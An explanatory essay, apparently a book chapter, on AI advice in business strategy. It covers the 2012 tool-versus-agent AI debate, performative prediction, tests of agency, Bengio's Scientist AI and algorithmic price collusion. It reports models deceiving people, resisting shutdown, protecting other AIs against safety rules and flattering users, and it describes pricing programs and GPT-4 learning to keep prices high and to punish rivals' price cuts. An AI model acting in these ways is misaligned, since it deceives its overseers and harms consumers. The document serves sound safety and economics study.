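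The researchers trained linear probes, which are simple statistical models, to estimate hidden facts about each game from the language model's internal activity. They also asked the language model for the same facts in words. The probes were more accurate than its answers in four of five tasks, so the internal activity contained information that was missing from the answers.

They then calculated the best reply to the probe's estimate of the opponent's odds. In the two-action games, this reply would have earned more than the model's own choice about 95% of the time. Llama's own play closed only 34% of the gap between random and perfect play, and acting on the probe's estimate would have closed 96% of the rest. The models also failed to make good use of the estimates they stated in words.

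For example, a model advising the haulage firm might put the chance of a price cut by the rival at 80% and then recommend building the depot. If the depot earns 8 million without a price cut and loses 3 million with one, the expected value of building is 0.2 × 8 − 0.8 × 3 = −0.8 million. The forecast is reasonable, but the model has made a mistake in the easier step of using it to choose an action.

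Sobotka and colleagues also tried to influence the models' choices by shifting their internal activity towards a different belief about the opponent. In the two-action games, this moved choices in the expected direction in only about 70% of trials, compared with 50% by chance. The models also responded less to evidence as play went on. By the tenth round, the correlation between changes in their internal estimates and those required by Bayes' rule had fallen to less than half its initial value. A long negotiation could therefore leave a model relying on an outdated view of the other side.

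These results may not carry over to the leading models. All three models tested were much smaller, and in the two-action games they were prompted to reply with only the letter of the action they chose, so they couldn't write out the calculation first, as reasoning models usually do. The probes were also trained on the true answers, so they show what an outside program could recover from the network, which isn't necessarily what the network was using.

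Small models can also play the same game differently when the story around it changes. In *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking*, Lore and Heydari (2026) had models with 7 to 9 billion parameters play a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, framed as a business matter, a team project or one of several other situations. They measured how much the average cooperation rate varied between rounds, as its typical distance from a smoothed trend. For Qwen 2.5 7B, this distance was 0.41 in the business version and 0.04 in the team version, on a scale from 0 to 1. When the players could exchange a one-sentence message before each move, the business figure fell below 0.01. We can learn little about the best models from ones this small, but o3-mini's collapse after one added instruction in the battery simulation suggests larger models can be sensitive to wording too.

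Narrow optimisation can fix part of this. Working out the best reply to a given forecast is a well-defined problem that an ordinary program solves without error. Sobotka and colleagues found that writing the probe's estimate into the prompt didn't reliably raise a model's payoffs. The firm would do better to have the language model suggest options and estimate the chance of a price cut, and then use a program to calculate what each option is worth. The owners could then see which forecast the recommendation depends on and question it. The combination is still limited by the language model's framing and forecasts, because the program can't check whether 80% is right or whether the model has left out an option.

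Forecasts of this kind are easiest to trust when there is a record to check them against. Csaszar, Lee and colleagues (2026) expect AI to enter strategy where its performance is easiest to measure, rather than where the reasoning is deepest. The haulage firm could test a model on a hundred past acquisitions before asking it to rank the next ten. The firm has no such record for sharing a network with its rivals, and won't get one unless somebody tries it.

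## Whether a system that only gives advice is a mere tool

The haulage firm can't check most strategic advice against a record, but its owners can still make the decision themselves. If a system recommends building the depot, they can still rent. In 2012 two writers on AI safety disagreed about how much protection this would give if the system were far more capable than its users.

### Google Maps as a model for general AI

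In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) explained why GiveWell would not recommend the institute, a research charity that hoped to design a safe superhuman AI. The institute assumed that such an AI would be an agent, which selects actions for their effects and carries them out. Karnofsky thought the institute had overlooked a safer design.

He started with Google Maps, which considers several routes, scores each on factors such as distance and traffic, and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore it. He then claimed that nearly all software works like this, or easily could. IBM's program Watson spoke its answers when it played the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but its programmers could have had it list its top candidates with their scores. He also thought, without much confidence, that intelligence involves listing possible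 actions and scoring them before carrying any out. If programmers can separate the scoring from the execution, they can leave out the execution, and a general AI could work like Google Maps. His instructions for a tool and for an agent differ only in the last step.

| Step | Tool | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Calculate which action would make a quantity *P* largest, using the existing data *D* | Calculate which action would make a quantity *P* largest, using the existing data *D* |
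| 2 | Show the user this action, its likely consequences and other actions that score well | Carry out the action |

The tool's instructions do not include making *P* large. Karnofsky therefore called it a "category error" to describe such a program as wanting something, and he saw no reason to expect its display to be deceptive. It might misinterpret a question and put the wrong option first, but that would be an error rather than deception. He contrasted such a tool with the institute's usual picture of an "oracle", an AI with its own goals that people lock in a box and question.

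Some critics told Karnofsky that a tool would need to gather data, which is already a kind of action. He answered that a tool treats its data as fixed and can recommend collecting more. Others expected an AI that rewrites its own code to become an agent. Karnofsky thought people could run the rewriting for a set number of rounds and stop with a better tool. He accepted that some people might race to launch agents to gain power, but he expected them to ignore safety theory, so he thought security measures would do more good than the institute's research.

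### Yudkowsky's reply

The institute's co-founder answered him in Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012). Karnofsky had sketched his program in a few lines of code, which amount to

$$a^* = \arg\max_{a\in A} u\big(m(a,D)\big), \quad\text{then}\quad \text{report}(a^*).$$

Here $A$ is the set of possible actions, $m$ predicts the outcome of an action from the data $D$, and $u$ scores that outcome by what the user asked for. Yudkowsky pointed out that the sketch didn't explain how the program would work out $u$ from a request, where the world model $m$ would come from, how the search would find a good action without trying them all, or how the report would make the action clear to a person. He called these four parts "magical", meaning only that nobody had said how they would work.

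The haulage firm met the difficulties with goals and world models in its redundancies and the lorry ban. The search raises another difficulty. Dijkstra's method is certain to find the fastest route on the five-junction map, but programmers often accept an approximation on much larger problems. Yudkowsky's example was weighted A*, which scores each junction by adding the minutes driven so far to a weight times a guess at the minutes remaining. It always continues from the junction with the lowest score.

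Suppose the guesses are 7 minutes from B, 5 from C and 3 from D, none of which is too high, and the weight is 2. From A, junction B scores 4 + 2 × 7 = 18 and C scores 2 + 2 × 5 = 12, so the program continues from C. E then scores 14, B 17 and D 16, so the program stops at E and returns A–C–E, which takes 14 minutes. The fastest route takes 11, and the program would have returned it if the guesses for B and D had been 4 and 2. The map and the objective are the same, so the difference comes entirely from the search. For a question such as how to cure a disease, Yudkowsky expected even a very good program to return whichever good answer its methods made easy to find.

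People may also be unable to check the answer. Deep Blue's full reason for moving a pawn was a tree of billions of possible continuations. A more advanced system might recommend a DNA sequence for a protein meant to cure cancer, and a biologist couldn't tell by reading the sequence whether the protein would fold as predicted.

Programmers could respond by adding the user's understanding of the plan to the objective, but the program would then choose its explanations by their effect on people. In an example Yudkowsky simplified from a forum commenter, someone asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program reports, with 99.999% reliability, that the patient will soon die whatever anyone does. The patient believes this and kills themselves, which eliminates the disease at no cost and makes the prediction true. An objective based on good outcomes instead of accurate beliefs could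 reward a false explanation that leads the patient to a good treatment. One based on the patient's happiness could reward persuading the patient to take drugs.

Karnofsky suggested in the comments that the program could print its plan by a fixed procedure with no objective of its own. This blocks the example, because the program no longer picks its words for their effect. Yudkowsky replied that any plan has too many consequences to list, so something has to select the ones that matter. Suppose two plans both rescue someone's grandmother from a burning house, but one destroys her music collection. A procedure without information about what she values may describe them as equivalent.

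Karnofsky answered that Google Maps doesn't think as he does either, yet its display lets him understand its predictions. He said software developers had repeatedly solved this kind of problem by building something, looking at the results and adjusting it. Yudkowsky doubted that this method would work for general AI. The winning entry in Netflix's competition to predict film ratings had blended 107 algorithms, and he thought people would struggle to learn why it recommended anything. Karnofsky suspected that its developers had good ways of finding out. He could be right about Netflix but wrong about general AI, because viewers soon learn whether a film was worth watching, while the results of a general AI's advice may take longer to judge.

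Yudkowsky also rejected the premise that software normally just gives advice. A computer reallocates its memory without asking the user, and a car's stability control applies the brakes without suggesting it first. People notice the programs that consult them and overlook the much larger amount of code that acts without doing so.

### Which objections apply to present advice

The failure in the story about the cheapest cure could happen only with a very capable system, one that can predict how a person will react to many possible reports and search for the one with the best result. Neither a route planner nor a program that ranks ten depot sites models its user's state of mind. Ordinary planning programs are safe from this failure for the reason Karnofsky gave, and also simply because they lack the ability.

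The other objections don't depend on superhuman ability. A depot program can already have the wrong objective, an outdated model or a search method that favours certain answers. Its users often can't follow its reasoning, but this matters less when they can test the result. A driver can time the route, and a laboratory can make the protein and see how it folds. The owners of the haulage firm can't try out a depot in the same way, so they depend much more on the explanation.

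Language models that agree with users' false statements, a tendency called sycophancy, already show a weak form of the manipulation that worried Yudkowsky, without any elaborate plan. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) note in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* that sycophancy can harm vulnerable people by validating dangerous beliefs. A sycophantic model may also give an owner who has already decided to build a more enthusiastic report than the figures justify.

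### When advice changes what it predicts

A commenter in the forum thread *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* noticed an ambiguity in the prediction step. The program could predict what happens if people carry out an action, or what happens if its own computation outputs that action. These predictions can differ, and a program that uses the second chooses what to display based on how that output will affect people.

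In the haulage firm's first table, building the depot had an expected profit of 3.6 million and renting 1.4 million. Suppose that if the system displays these figures, there is a 60% chance that the owners build and a 40% chance that they rent. If it falsely displays 9 million for building, the chance that they build rises to 95%. A program that scores the firm's actions compares 3.6 with 1.4, recommends building and displays both figures honestly. A program that scores its own displays compares

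$$0.6\times3.6+0.4\times1.4=2.72 \quad\text{with}\quad 0.95\times3.6+0.05\times1.4=3.49,$$

and displays the false figure. Both programs have the firm's profit as their objective. Karnofsky's tool is the one that scores actions, and his argument works only as long as the programmers can keep it that way.

A program that only scores actions may still influence what it forecasts. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, discuss this as performative prediction, in which a forecast changes the chance of the event it is about. Suppose a system publishes the chance that a firm's depot will close within a year, and the drivers read it. If the forecast is above 50%, many of them find other jobs and the chance of closure becomes 95%. Otherwise they stay, and the chance is 10%. Publishing either 10% or 95% would therefore make the forecast accurate,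 so the system cannot choose between them on accuracy, however much evidence it has about the depot.

A training process might select one of these systems over the other by accident. If a forecast $p$ is accurate, its expected squared error is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.09 for a forecast of 10% and 0.0475 for a forecast of 95%. A process that selected systems for the accuracy of their published forecasts would therefore favour the system that closes the depot. Bengio and colleagues raise the general worry that a good strategy for making accurate long-term predictions might involve making the world more predictable.

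Forecasts can also defeat themselves. Suppose a forecast above 50% alarms the owners into spending money on the depot, which cuts the chance of closure to 10%, and any lower forecast leaves them complacent, so that the chance is 80%. Then no published number is accurate. (If people's reactions changed smoothly with the forecast, at least one accurate number would always exist, by the fixed-point theorem that Nash used.)

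One remedy is to ask for the chance of closure if nobody sees the forecast. Bengio and colleagues recommend such hypothetical questions because the answer doesn't depend on how people react to it. The owners might learn, for example, that the chance is 30% if the forecast stays unpublished. But that figure applies only if the drivers never read it, so the owners still have to work out what will happen if they pin it to the noticeboard.

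### A test of agency

The tool and the agent in Karnofsky's table differ in their code, but reading the code of a trained neural network doesn't show which of the two it is. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes an experimental test instead. It defines agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world in a different way.

Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9 and otherwise in the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it chose with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. If it chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability

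$$0.75\times0.9+0.25\times0.1=0.7.$$

If the mouse chooses left, the probability is 0.3. The experimenters then move the cheese so that it is usually on the left, and give the mouse enough trials to learn this. A mouse that switches to the left has adapted. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe wouldn't change if the pipe became wider, so it is not an agent, however well it blocks the water.

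The formal version separates events from the rules that govern them. Let $D$ be a possible decision, such as the mouse's choice of direction, and let $U$ be a later outcome, such as whether it gets the cheese. Let $\tilde D$ be the rule that determines $D$, and $\tilde U$ the rule by which $U$ depends on earlier events. With all other rules held fixed, $D$ is a decision aimed at $U$ if

- $\tilde D$ changes when the experimenters change $\tilde U$, even if nothing else depends on $U$; and
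- $\tilde D$ stops responding to $\tilde U$ when the experimenters prevent $D$ from affecting anything.

The first condition separates ends from means. For example, the mouse responds to changes in the ice only because the mouse's position affects whether it eats. The second condition requires that the system respond because of what its choice can cause.

Whether a system that only gives advice is a mere tool can depend on what counts as part of the system. One test for an agent is whether it would act differently if it knew its actions had different effects. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat carries on as before, so it isn't an agent. Its designers would have built a different thermostat had they known about the rewiring, so the thermostat and its designers together are an agent. Kenton and colleagues treat most trained AI systems in the same way. A finished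 network with fixed settings usually fails the test, while the process that trained it passes.

The test also applies to a route planner, with the displayed route as $D$ and the driver's journey time as $U$. When roadworks slow a road, a planner with a fixed map still displays the same route, so it fails the test. A planner with live traffic data displays a new route, but it would do so even if drivers couldn't see the screen. Its response doesn't depend on how the display affects journey time, so it fails the second condition. A service that tried different displays to learn which got drivers home soonest would pass.

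For a chess program playing a game, $D$ is its move and $U$ is the result. Suppose the organisers change the rules so that a player wins by losing every piece. A program with the old rules built in plays as usual and fails the test. A program that reads the rules before it searches passes, because it will change its moves, and if the rules made its moves irrelevant to the result, it would have no basis for preferring one to another. When the same program runs on a commentator's screen, it displays its preferred move whether or not a player can see it. It is therefore an agent when it plays and a tool when it only shows moves to a commentator, much as Karnofsky said.

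We can test whether a strategic adviser's recommendations are aimed at influencing what the firm does by letting it learn that the owners always do the opposite of what it recommends. If it starts recommending that they rent, so that they will build the depot, its advice has that aim. If it keeps recommending the depot because the depot is the better investment, as a planning program of the kind in Karnofsky's table would, its advice doesn't. With a language model, the result may depend on the prompt, since a user can ask it which option is better or ask it to get the owners to build.

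Training also affects whether a system is a mere tool. Kenton and colleagues examine a proposal to stop recommender systems from pushing people towards extreme views. The system would choose content by the clicks that a model of the user predicts, instead of by actual clicks. But if developers build that model from records of users' behaviour, a change in how people react to the content still changes what the system recommends, so by the test it is still influencing people in a goal-directed way. A language model trained on users' approval is in a similar position. Its settings may be fixed once training ends, but training would have produced different advice if different advice had pleased people.

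MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) object in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* that the test gives only a yes-or-no answer, and that researchers have to decide by hand which variables count as rules. Kenton and colleagues accept that what counts as a decision depends on the choice of variables. An analysis of the adviser can't detect any influence on the owners' reactions if it leaves those reactions out.

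MacDermott and colleagues offer a graded measure. It compares how well two hypotheses predict a system's choices: that it pursues a given goal with some degree of competence, and that it chooses at random. For a choice between two options, the score is

$$\max_{\beta}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_\beta(D)\big]-\log\tfrac12,$$

where $\pi_\beta(D)$ is the probability that the goal hypothesis gives to the system's actual choice and $\beta$ is the assumed competence. A mouse that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time scores −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19. One that always does so scores 0.69, the maximum. An adviser that could word each report cautiously or enthusiastically, and in 80% of cases picked the wording more likely to make the client renew its subscription, would also score 0.19 for that goal. So would an adviser that picked the less profitable wording equally often, because the measure ignores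 direction. It helps most when people already suspect what the goal might be, although MacDermott and colleagues extend it to whole families of possible goals.

### Dangerous plans without an agent

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a different criticism of tools in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). A powerful search for plans can be dangerous even if the program that carries it out has no goals beyond the search, because the best-scoring plan may meet the user's criterion in a way nobody intended. He illustrated this with an experiment in which a program searched for a circuit to produce a regular oscillating signal. One circuit it found was a radio receiver that used the tracks on the circuit board as an aerial and picked up signals from nearby computers. No one would call that program an agent, and the result was harmless, but its designers had not imagined the solution.

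A program that only gives advice can still lead to harm if somebody carries out a harmful plan believing it is safe. Suppose one business plan in ten thousand earns extra profit through a harm the haulage firm's owners wouldn't notice. If they think of twenty plans themselves, there is about a 0.2% chance that any of them is of this kind. A program that compares a million plans will come across about a hundred like this. Since the harm raises the profit, one of them may well rank first, and the owners' approval wouldn't protect them from a harm they can't recognise.

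As with poor proxies, the danger is much smaller for a narrow system, because it can only choose from its list. The risk grows with the range of plans the program can express, but that range also makes a general system more useful for strategy.

### Scientist AI

In 2025, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, and his colleagues proposed the "Scientist AI", a general system designed to remain a tool. Like Drexler's collection of services, it is an attempt to get the benefits of general AI without a general agent. They argue that dangerous agency requires intelligence, a range of possible actions and the pursuit of goals. Narrow systems are safer because their intelligence is limited. The Scientist AI would keep the intelligence, but it would only estimate probabilities and would have no goals.

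It has two parts. A world model proposes theories that explain the data, and gives more weight to theories that fit well and are short. An inference machine then answers questions by averaging over the theories:

$$P(Y\mid X,D)=\sum_T P(T\mid D)\,P(Y\mid X,T),$$

where $X$ is the question, $Y$ a possible answer, $D$ the data and $T$ a theory. Suppose two theories explain the data on traffic laws equally well, and one puts the chance of a lorry ban at 30% and the other at 2%. If they have equal weight, the answer is 16%. Ordinary training gives a network no reason to prefer this average to either theory, so it might settle on 2% and be badly overconfident.

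The system would also treat a text as evidence that somebody wrote it, rather than as a fact or an example to imitate. If a consultant claims that the depot will succeed, the system's theories have to explain why the consultant said so, and the consultant's fee might be the reason. The system would answer each question with no memory of earlier ones. Bengio and colleagues think that a theory with a hidden agenda would be at a disadvantage because it would be longer. Ten extra bits of description reduce a theory's initial weight by a factor of 1,024.

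They list several weaknesses themselves. A user could turn the system into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do to reach some goal, carrying out the answer and feeding back the results. Asking for plans could also bring back the risks of goal-seeking. The search for theories can miss a good one, so averaging wouldn't have helped the haulage firm if none of the theories it found included a ban. As of 2025, researchers had tried the methods for learning such theories only on small, specialised problems.

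Bengio and colleagues (2026) try to prove that the predictor would be safe. Their central requirement is "consequence-invariant" training, in which each adjustment to the predictor depends only on a fixed set of data and the initial weights of theories, never on what happened after somebody used an answer. This would rule out the process that favoured closing the depot. They argue that a predictor could cause serious harm only by underestimating danger in a coordinated way across many questions. Such predictors are a tiny share of all possible ones, and nothing in training favours them, so they conclude that training is very unlikely to produce one.

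This argument is appealing if errors are independent, but in neural networks they often are not. In a simplified case where a disaster required 50 particular errors, each with an independent chance of one half, the probability of all 50 would be about one in a quadrillion. But KataGo misjudged one ring of stones after another, probably because of a single flawed shortcut, and nobody had trained it to lose those games. The theorem accounts for such accidental patterns only through its assumptions about training, which a real system would have to satisfy.

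Before the system releases an answer, a guardrail compares the chance of a specified harm if it gives the answer, $p_1$, with the chance if it stays silent, $p_0$. It withholds the answer when

$$\log\frac{p_1}{1-p_1}-\log\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}>\alpha.$$

If giving the answer would raise the chance of harm from 1% to 3%, the left side is 1.12, so a limit of $\alpha=1$ would block the answer. The guardrail therefore depends on a prediction of what will happen if the system gives this answer, which the predictor must ignore. By Kenton and colleagues' test, the guardrail's choice between answering and staying silent is aimed at preventing harm. Bengio and colleagues accept this, and want any agency to be in code that people can read and audit rather than in the predictor.

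*An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), an announcement by LawZero, the non-profit behind the work, calls the framework a fundamental shift in the development of safe AI. The paper makes narrower claims. It covers hidden goals in the predictor, but not ordinary errors or deliberate misuse, and it gives only requirements, not a finished method, for the step that separates facts from claims. *AI Safety* (2026) treats the predictor as one part of a larger safety system that also needs independent verification and operational controls.

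### The 2012 argument and the agents of 2026

By late 2026, companies were selling general-purpose AI agents that write and run code, send email and make purchases, often without a person approving each step. Karnofsky had expected general AI to arrive as a tool by default. The first widely used chatbots came close to this, since they only produced text for people to read. But developers soon connected the same kind of model to programs that carry out what it writes. (The writer Gwern Branwen had argued in 2016 that agents would outcompete tools.)

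Karnofsky was right that programmers can separate execution from the rest, because they decide whether a model's draft message goes to the user or straight to the customer. But this separation reveals much less than he hoped. He pictured a list of actions with a score beside each. A language model scores possible next tokens, not business plans, so there is usually no such list to display. It can write an explanation of its advice, but that explanation is more output from the same network. Yudkowsky's warning that people would struggle to understand these systems has held up well.

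In 2012 he described getting an AI to understand human language as a very hard problem, and wondered how a program would know that a grandmother's music collection mattered. Current language models usually handle requests in ordinary language easily. Developers have largely worked as Karnofsky recommended, building, testing and adjusting systems without first proving them safe. This has made the systems useful but not reliably honest. The 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues cites documented cases of models deceiving people and resisting shutdown, and *AI Safety* mentions models that broke safety rules to protect other AIs.

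In their 2012 arguments, neither man anticipated where this behaviour might come from. They were debating whether a program with a written objective would deceive anyone because of its instructions. Bengio and colleagues suspect that language models pick up human drives by imitating human text, and that training for approval then makes the problem worse. If so, a model can give manipulative advice even though its code doesn't tell it to maximise anything, and removing its ability to act doesn't make the advice honest.

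The owners of the haulage firm can run a rough version of Kenton and colleagues' experiment. They can give a language model the same figures in two separate conversations, saying in one that they are keen to build a depot and in the other that they are keen to rent one. If the recommendation changes with the stated preference, the model is responding to that preference rather than to the facts about the depot.

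## How advice turns into delegated decisions

Testing an adviser protects the haulage firm only while its owners still make the decisions, and they could lose that role without agreeing to give it up. After two years of good recommendations, a manager may start approving them without reading them, and the firm may then question whether it still needs him.

Gwern Branwen thinks the drift from advice to delegated decisions is very hard to resist. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), he argues against Karnofsky's idea of building general AI as a tool. He says systems that act will displace systems that advise because acting systems are worth more to their users and become more intelligent by choosing actions.

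### The cost of waiting for a person

Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, limits how much a process can gain when only part of it gets faster. If a step takes up a fraction $p$ of the total time and becomes $s$ times faster, the whole process becomes faster by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-p)+p/s}.$$

Suppose a human overseer takes up half the time a trading system needs to act. Even if the calculations become instant, the system will only be twice as fast, while a competitor without an overseer can become much faster.

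Gwern adds that people can make the results worse. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of chess engines, players used to win by choosing well among the engines' suggestions. By his account, from about 2007 human mistakes, including clicks on the wrong square, decided more and more games. He also thinks that users want results rather than advice, just as drivers want directions only so that they can arrive.

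The speed argument is weak for the depot. Suppose the first delivery comes 100 weeks after the recommendation, mostly because of planning permission and building work, and the owners spend two of those weeks thinking it over. Skipping those two weeks would open the depot only 2% sooner. But a manager who needs ten minutes to approve a price can't supervise a program that changes prices every minute. Competition therefore pushes people out of fast, frequent decisions much more than out of slow, rare ones. The chess evidence also applies less well to the depot. Chess players could see that human corrections were losing games, but nobody at the haulage firm could tell so easily whether the owners' changes to a depot plan had made it worse. The owners may also want to run the firm themselves, whereas few drivers care about choosing each turn.

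Removing people also carries risks. In 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $400 million in under an hour before anyone stopped it. Gwern accepts that regulation, fear of rare disasters and the risk of many systems failing together may slow or stop the adoption of agents, but he expects the pressure to adopt them to remain.

Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, requires every company director to be human, but directors can still approve whatever their software recommends. Liability gives them a reason to check those recommendations more closely, because they or their company must pay if the decision breaks the law. But liability has this effect only if a court can connect the harm to somebody's conduct, which has proved difficult with pricing software.

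### Learning by acting

The other half of Gwern's argument concerns intelligence. Suppose a program has to find the most that customers will pay for a delivery, and they all have the same limit, a whole number of pounds from 1 to 1,024. If the program chooses which prices to try, each answer can halve the remaining possibilities, so ten tries are enough. If it only sees results for prices someone else picked at random, it will need about 1,500 results on average to be certain.

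Gwern finds the same advantage throughout machine learning. Systems do better when they can choose which parts of an input to process, how long to keep calculating and which data to learn from. AlphaGo began by predicting human moves and became superhuman only after it played against itself. YouTube also saw an improvement when it replaced a system that predicted the next video with one that accounted for the later effects of its recommendations. One of the researchers called it the largest from a single launch in two years, and explained that "we can really lead the users toward a different state".

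Most of these choices happen inside the computer, though. An adviser can spend longer on a promising depot site, or ask for more figures about it, without the authority to sign a lease. So Gwern's examples show that a good adviser needs some of an agent's abilities, but not that it needs power over the firm.

Acting in the world gives an agent an advantage where trials are cheap and results come quickly, as with prices and videos, but the haulage firm can't experiment with depots in that way. Gwern gives a short proof that an agent can always match a tool if it has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help, since it can then choose to only communicate. The firm can't provide that data, because a single failed depot could bankrupt it.

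### Four levels of authority

Csaszar and colleagues describe the steps between advice and delegation as a ladder modelled on a human strategist's career. The haulage firm examples are illustrations.

| Tier | Human equivalent | At the haulage firm |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Informational support | Analyst | Summarises news about rivals and planning rules |
| 2. Tactical recommender | Associate | Proposes five depot sites and argues for each |
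| 3. Bounded operator | Unit manager | Resets delivery prices every hour, within limits |
| 4. Strategic executive | Chief executive | Decides to enter the region and commits the money |

The tiers measure authority, not task difficulty. How much authority a firm delegates should depend on four conditions. The firm must be able to score the system's decisions credibly and repeatedly, cap the losses or reverse the decision, and define a good result in terms the system can't easily exploit. Somebody must also be responsible for the outcome and able to audit the system.

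Hourly pricing can meet all four conditions. It produces thousands of results a year, the owners can set a highest and lowest price, profit is a usable objective, and a named manager can answer for the program. The depot decision can comfortably meet only the last condition. Its results take years, a lorry ban could cost the firm 20 million, and the owners disagree about what they want.

Csaszar and colleagues expect measurable performance to count for more than deep reasoning, because a firm that delegates sensibly looks at a system's record, whatever method produced it. They compare this with financial trading, where competition quickly moved decisions to machines once their results were measurably better. On this view, a simple pricing program with a good record will get authority long before a language model that can discuss the future of haulage expertly but has no such record.

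This forecast is convincing for careful firms, but firms may also delegate because software is cheap or because their competitors have done so. A firm can also delegate strategy without noticing. Csaszar and colleagues point out that routine decisions become strategic when together they determine how a firm competes. If the pricing program answers every rival's discount with a bigger one, it has started a price war, even though no single price change looked important.

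The conditions also cover only the firm's own results. A pricing program might score well because it serves customers better, or because it and its rivals have stopped competing, and the profit figures would look equally good either way.

### Programs that learn not to compete

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether simple pricing programs would learn to keep prices high without being told to. In their main experiment, two programs repeatedly set prices for two competing products. Each unit costs 1 to make. Ordinary competition between the two firms would lead to a price of about 1.47, while a monopolist selling both products would charge about 1.92.

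The programs use a method called Q-learning. Each keeps a table of estimates of how much profit it will eventually earn if it charges a certain price now, given the prices that both programs charged last time. With 15 possible prices, there are 15 × 15 = 225 situations and 15 choices in each, so the table has 3,375 entries. After every round the program adjusts one entry:

$$Q_{\text{new}}(s,a)=(1-\alpha)\,Q_{\text{old}}(s,a)+\alpha\big[\pi+\delta\max_{a'}Q_{\text{old}}(s',a')\big].$$

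Here $s$ is the situation, $a$ the price the program charged, $\pi$ the profit it earned and $s'$ the new situation. The learning rate $\alpha$ is 0.15, and the discount factor $\delta$ is 0.95, so profit in the next round counts for 5% less than profit now. If the old estimate was 5, the profit was 0.3 and the highest estimate for the new situation is 6, the new estimate is 0.85 × 5 + 0.15 × (0.3 + 0.95 × 6) = 5.15. The program usually charges the price with the highest estimate, but it also picks prices at random to gather information, often at first and almost never by the end.

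To measure the results, Calvano and colleagues calculate

$$\Delta=\frac{\bar\pi-\pi^N}{\pi^M-\pi^N},$$

where $\bar\pi$ is the average profit per firm after learning, $\pi^N$ the profit under ordinary competition and $\pi^M$ the profit under monopoly. Zero means full competition and 1 means a perfect cartel. Over 1,000 sessions, two programs reached an average of 0.85. Three reached 0.64 and four reached 0.56, although economists have usually found it hard to get more than two people to keep prices up in laboratory markets without talking.

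High prices alone could mean that the programs had learned badly, so the researchers forced one program to cut its price for a single round. When both had been charging 1.78, the other program cut its own price by about 13% in the next round, to roughly 1.54. Both then raised their prices again, and the punishment was usually over within five to seven rounds. The forced cut was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases. Programs without memory, which could not punish a price cut, kept prices close to the competitive level. The programs with memory had therefore learned something like a threat. Neshenko and Ryall's two producers also kept prices high, but only because neither had evidence that it could gain by producing more.

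Learning took an average of 850,000 rounds at one typical setting, which is more than 2,300 years of daily price changes or about 19 months of changes every minute. A supplier could train its programs in a simulation first, but real rivals might behave differently from simulated ones.

### Petrol stations in Germany

The best evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations, which must report their price changes to a public database. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied what happened after AI pricing software became widely available there in 2017. Clark and Ershov (2023), two members of that team, summarise the work in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*.

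Stations don't announce that they have bought such software, so the researchers looked for sudden changes in behaviour. They measured how often each station changed its price, how quickly it responded to competitors, and how strongly it responded to oil prices and to local weather. If at least two of the four measures changed abruptly within four weeks of each other, they counted the station as an adopter. About 20% of stations qualified, most in the summer of 2017.

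Adopters may differ from other stations in ways that also affect profit, such as having more ambitious managers. The researchers therefore used adoption across a station's whole brand to predict whether that station would adopt. They reasoned that a brand's headquarters may help its stations buy the software for reasons unrelated to any one station's manager.

By this method, adoption raised profit margins by roughly 15%. A station that had made 10 cents a litre would make 11.5. Stations without local competitors saw no increase, so better forecasting of demand can't be the main explanation. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only where every station adopted, by almost 40% compared with markets where none did. An earlier version of the study by Assad and her co-authors showed the same pattern but smaller increases, 9% overall and 28% in two-station markets where both adopted,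 so the exact size is uncertain.

Clark and Ershov also report that stations in fully automated markets became more likely to match a competitor's price cut at once, but no more likely to follow an increase. If a rival always matches a cut immediately, the cut wins few customers, so there is little point in making it. This looks like a milder form of the punishment in the simulations. Clark and Ershov can't tell whether competing stations had bought the same program, and they know of no direct evidence that any company broke the law. The software's developers say that most stations using it let it set prices without human intervention.

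### Language models as price setters

Language models don't need the long training that was the main reason to doubt that programs like those of Calvano and colleagues would matter in practice. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put GPT-4 in charge of each firm in almost the same simulated market. The models received recent prices and their own sales and profits. They could not communicate, and nobody told them that their competitor was a computer. Within 300 rounds they were charging well above the competitive price.

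The wording of the instructions made a large difference. Both versions made long-run profit the model's top priority. The first also warned against undermining profitability, while the second mentioned that pricing below the competitor usually sells more. The first version led to higher prices, with total profits close to a monopolist's. But when a model with the first version competed against a model with the second, the model with the second earned more. Each firm therefore has a reason to choose the second version, although both earn less if both choose it.

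Fish and colleagues also investigated why the models kept prices high. Each model wrote plans for its next round, and a few mentioned the danger of a price war. The researchers returned to earlier points in the simulation and replaced the model's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The next price rose by 0.039 on average, whereas it fell by 0.038 when the sentence was about undercutting the competitor. These effects are small compared with a monopoly mark-up of about 0.92, so fear of a price war is probably only part of the explanation.

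Telling the models to prefer early profits made almost no difference to the average price, which was 1.685 instead of 1.689. It should have lowered prices, because a future price war then matters less. In February 2026 the researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2, using only the instructions that had led to higher prices. The average price was 1.79, and the profits correspond to a $\Delta$ of 0.43. This $\Delta$ is about half of what the Q-learning programs reached, but GPT-5.2 took hundreds of rounds rather than hundreds of thousands.

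This happened in a simple market with two firms and stable customers, but a shopkeeper could still give a model an innocent instruction and get a price a cartel might charge. Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a seller into collusion, and it replied that it would not.

### How the law treats pricing software

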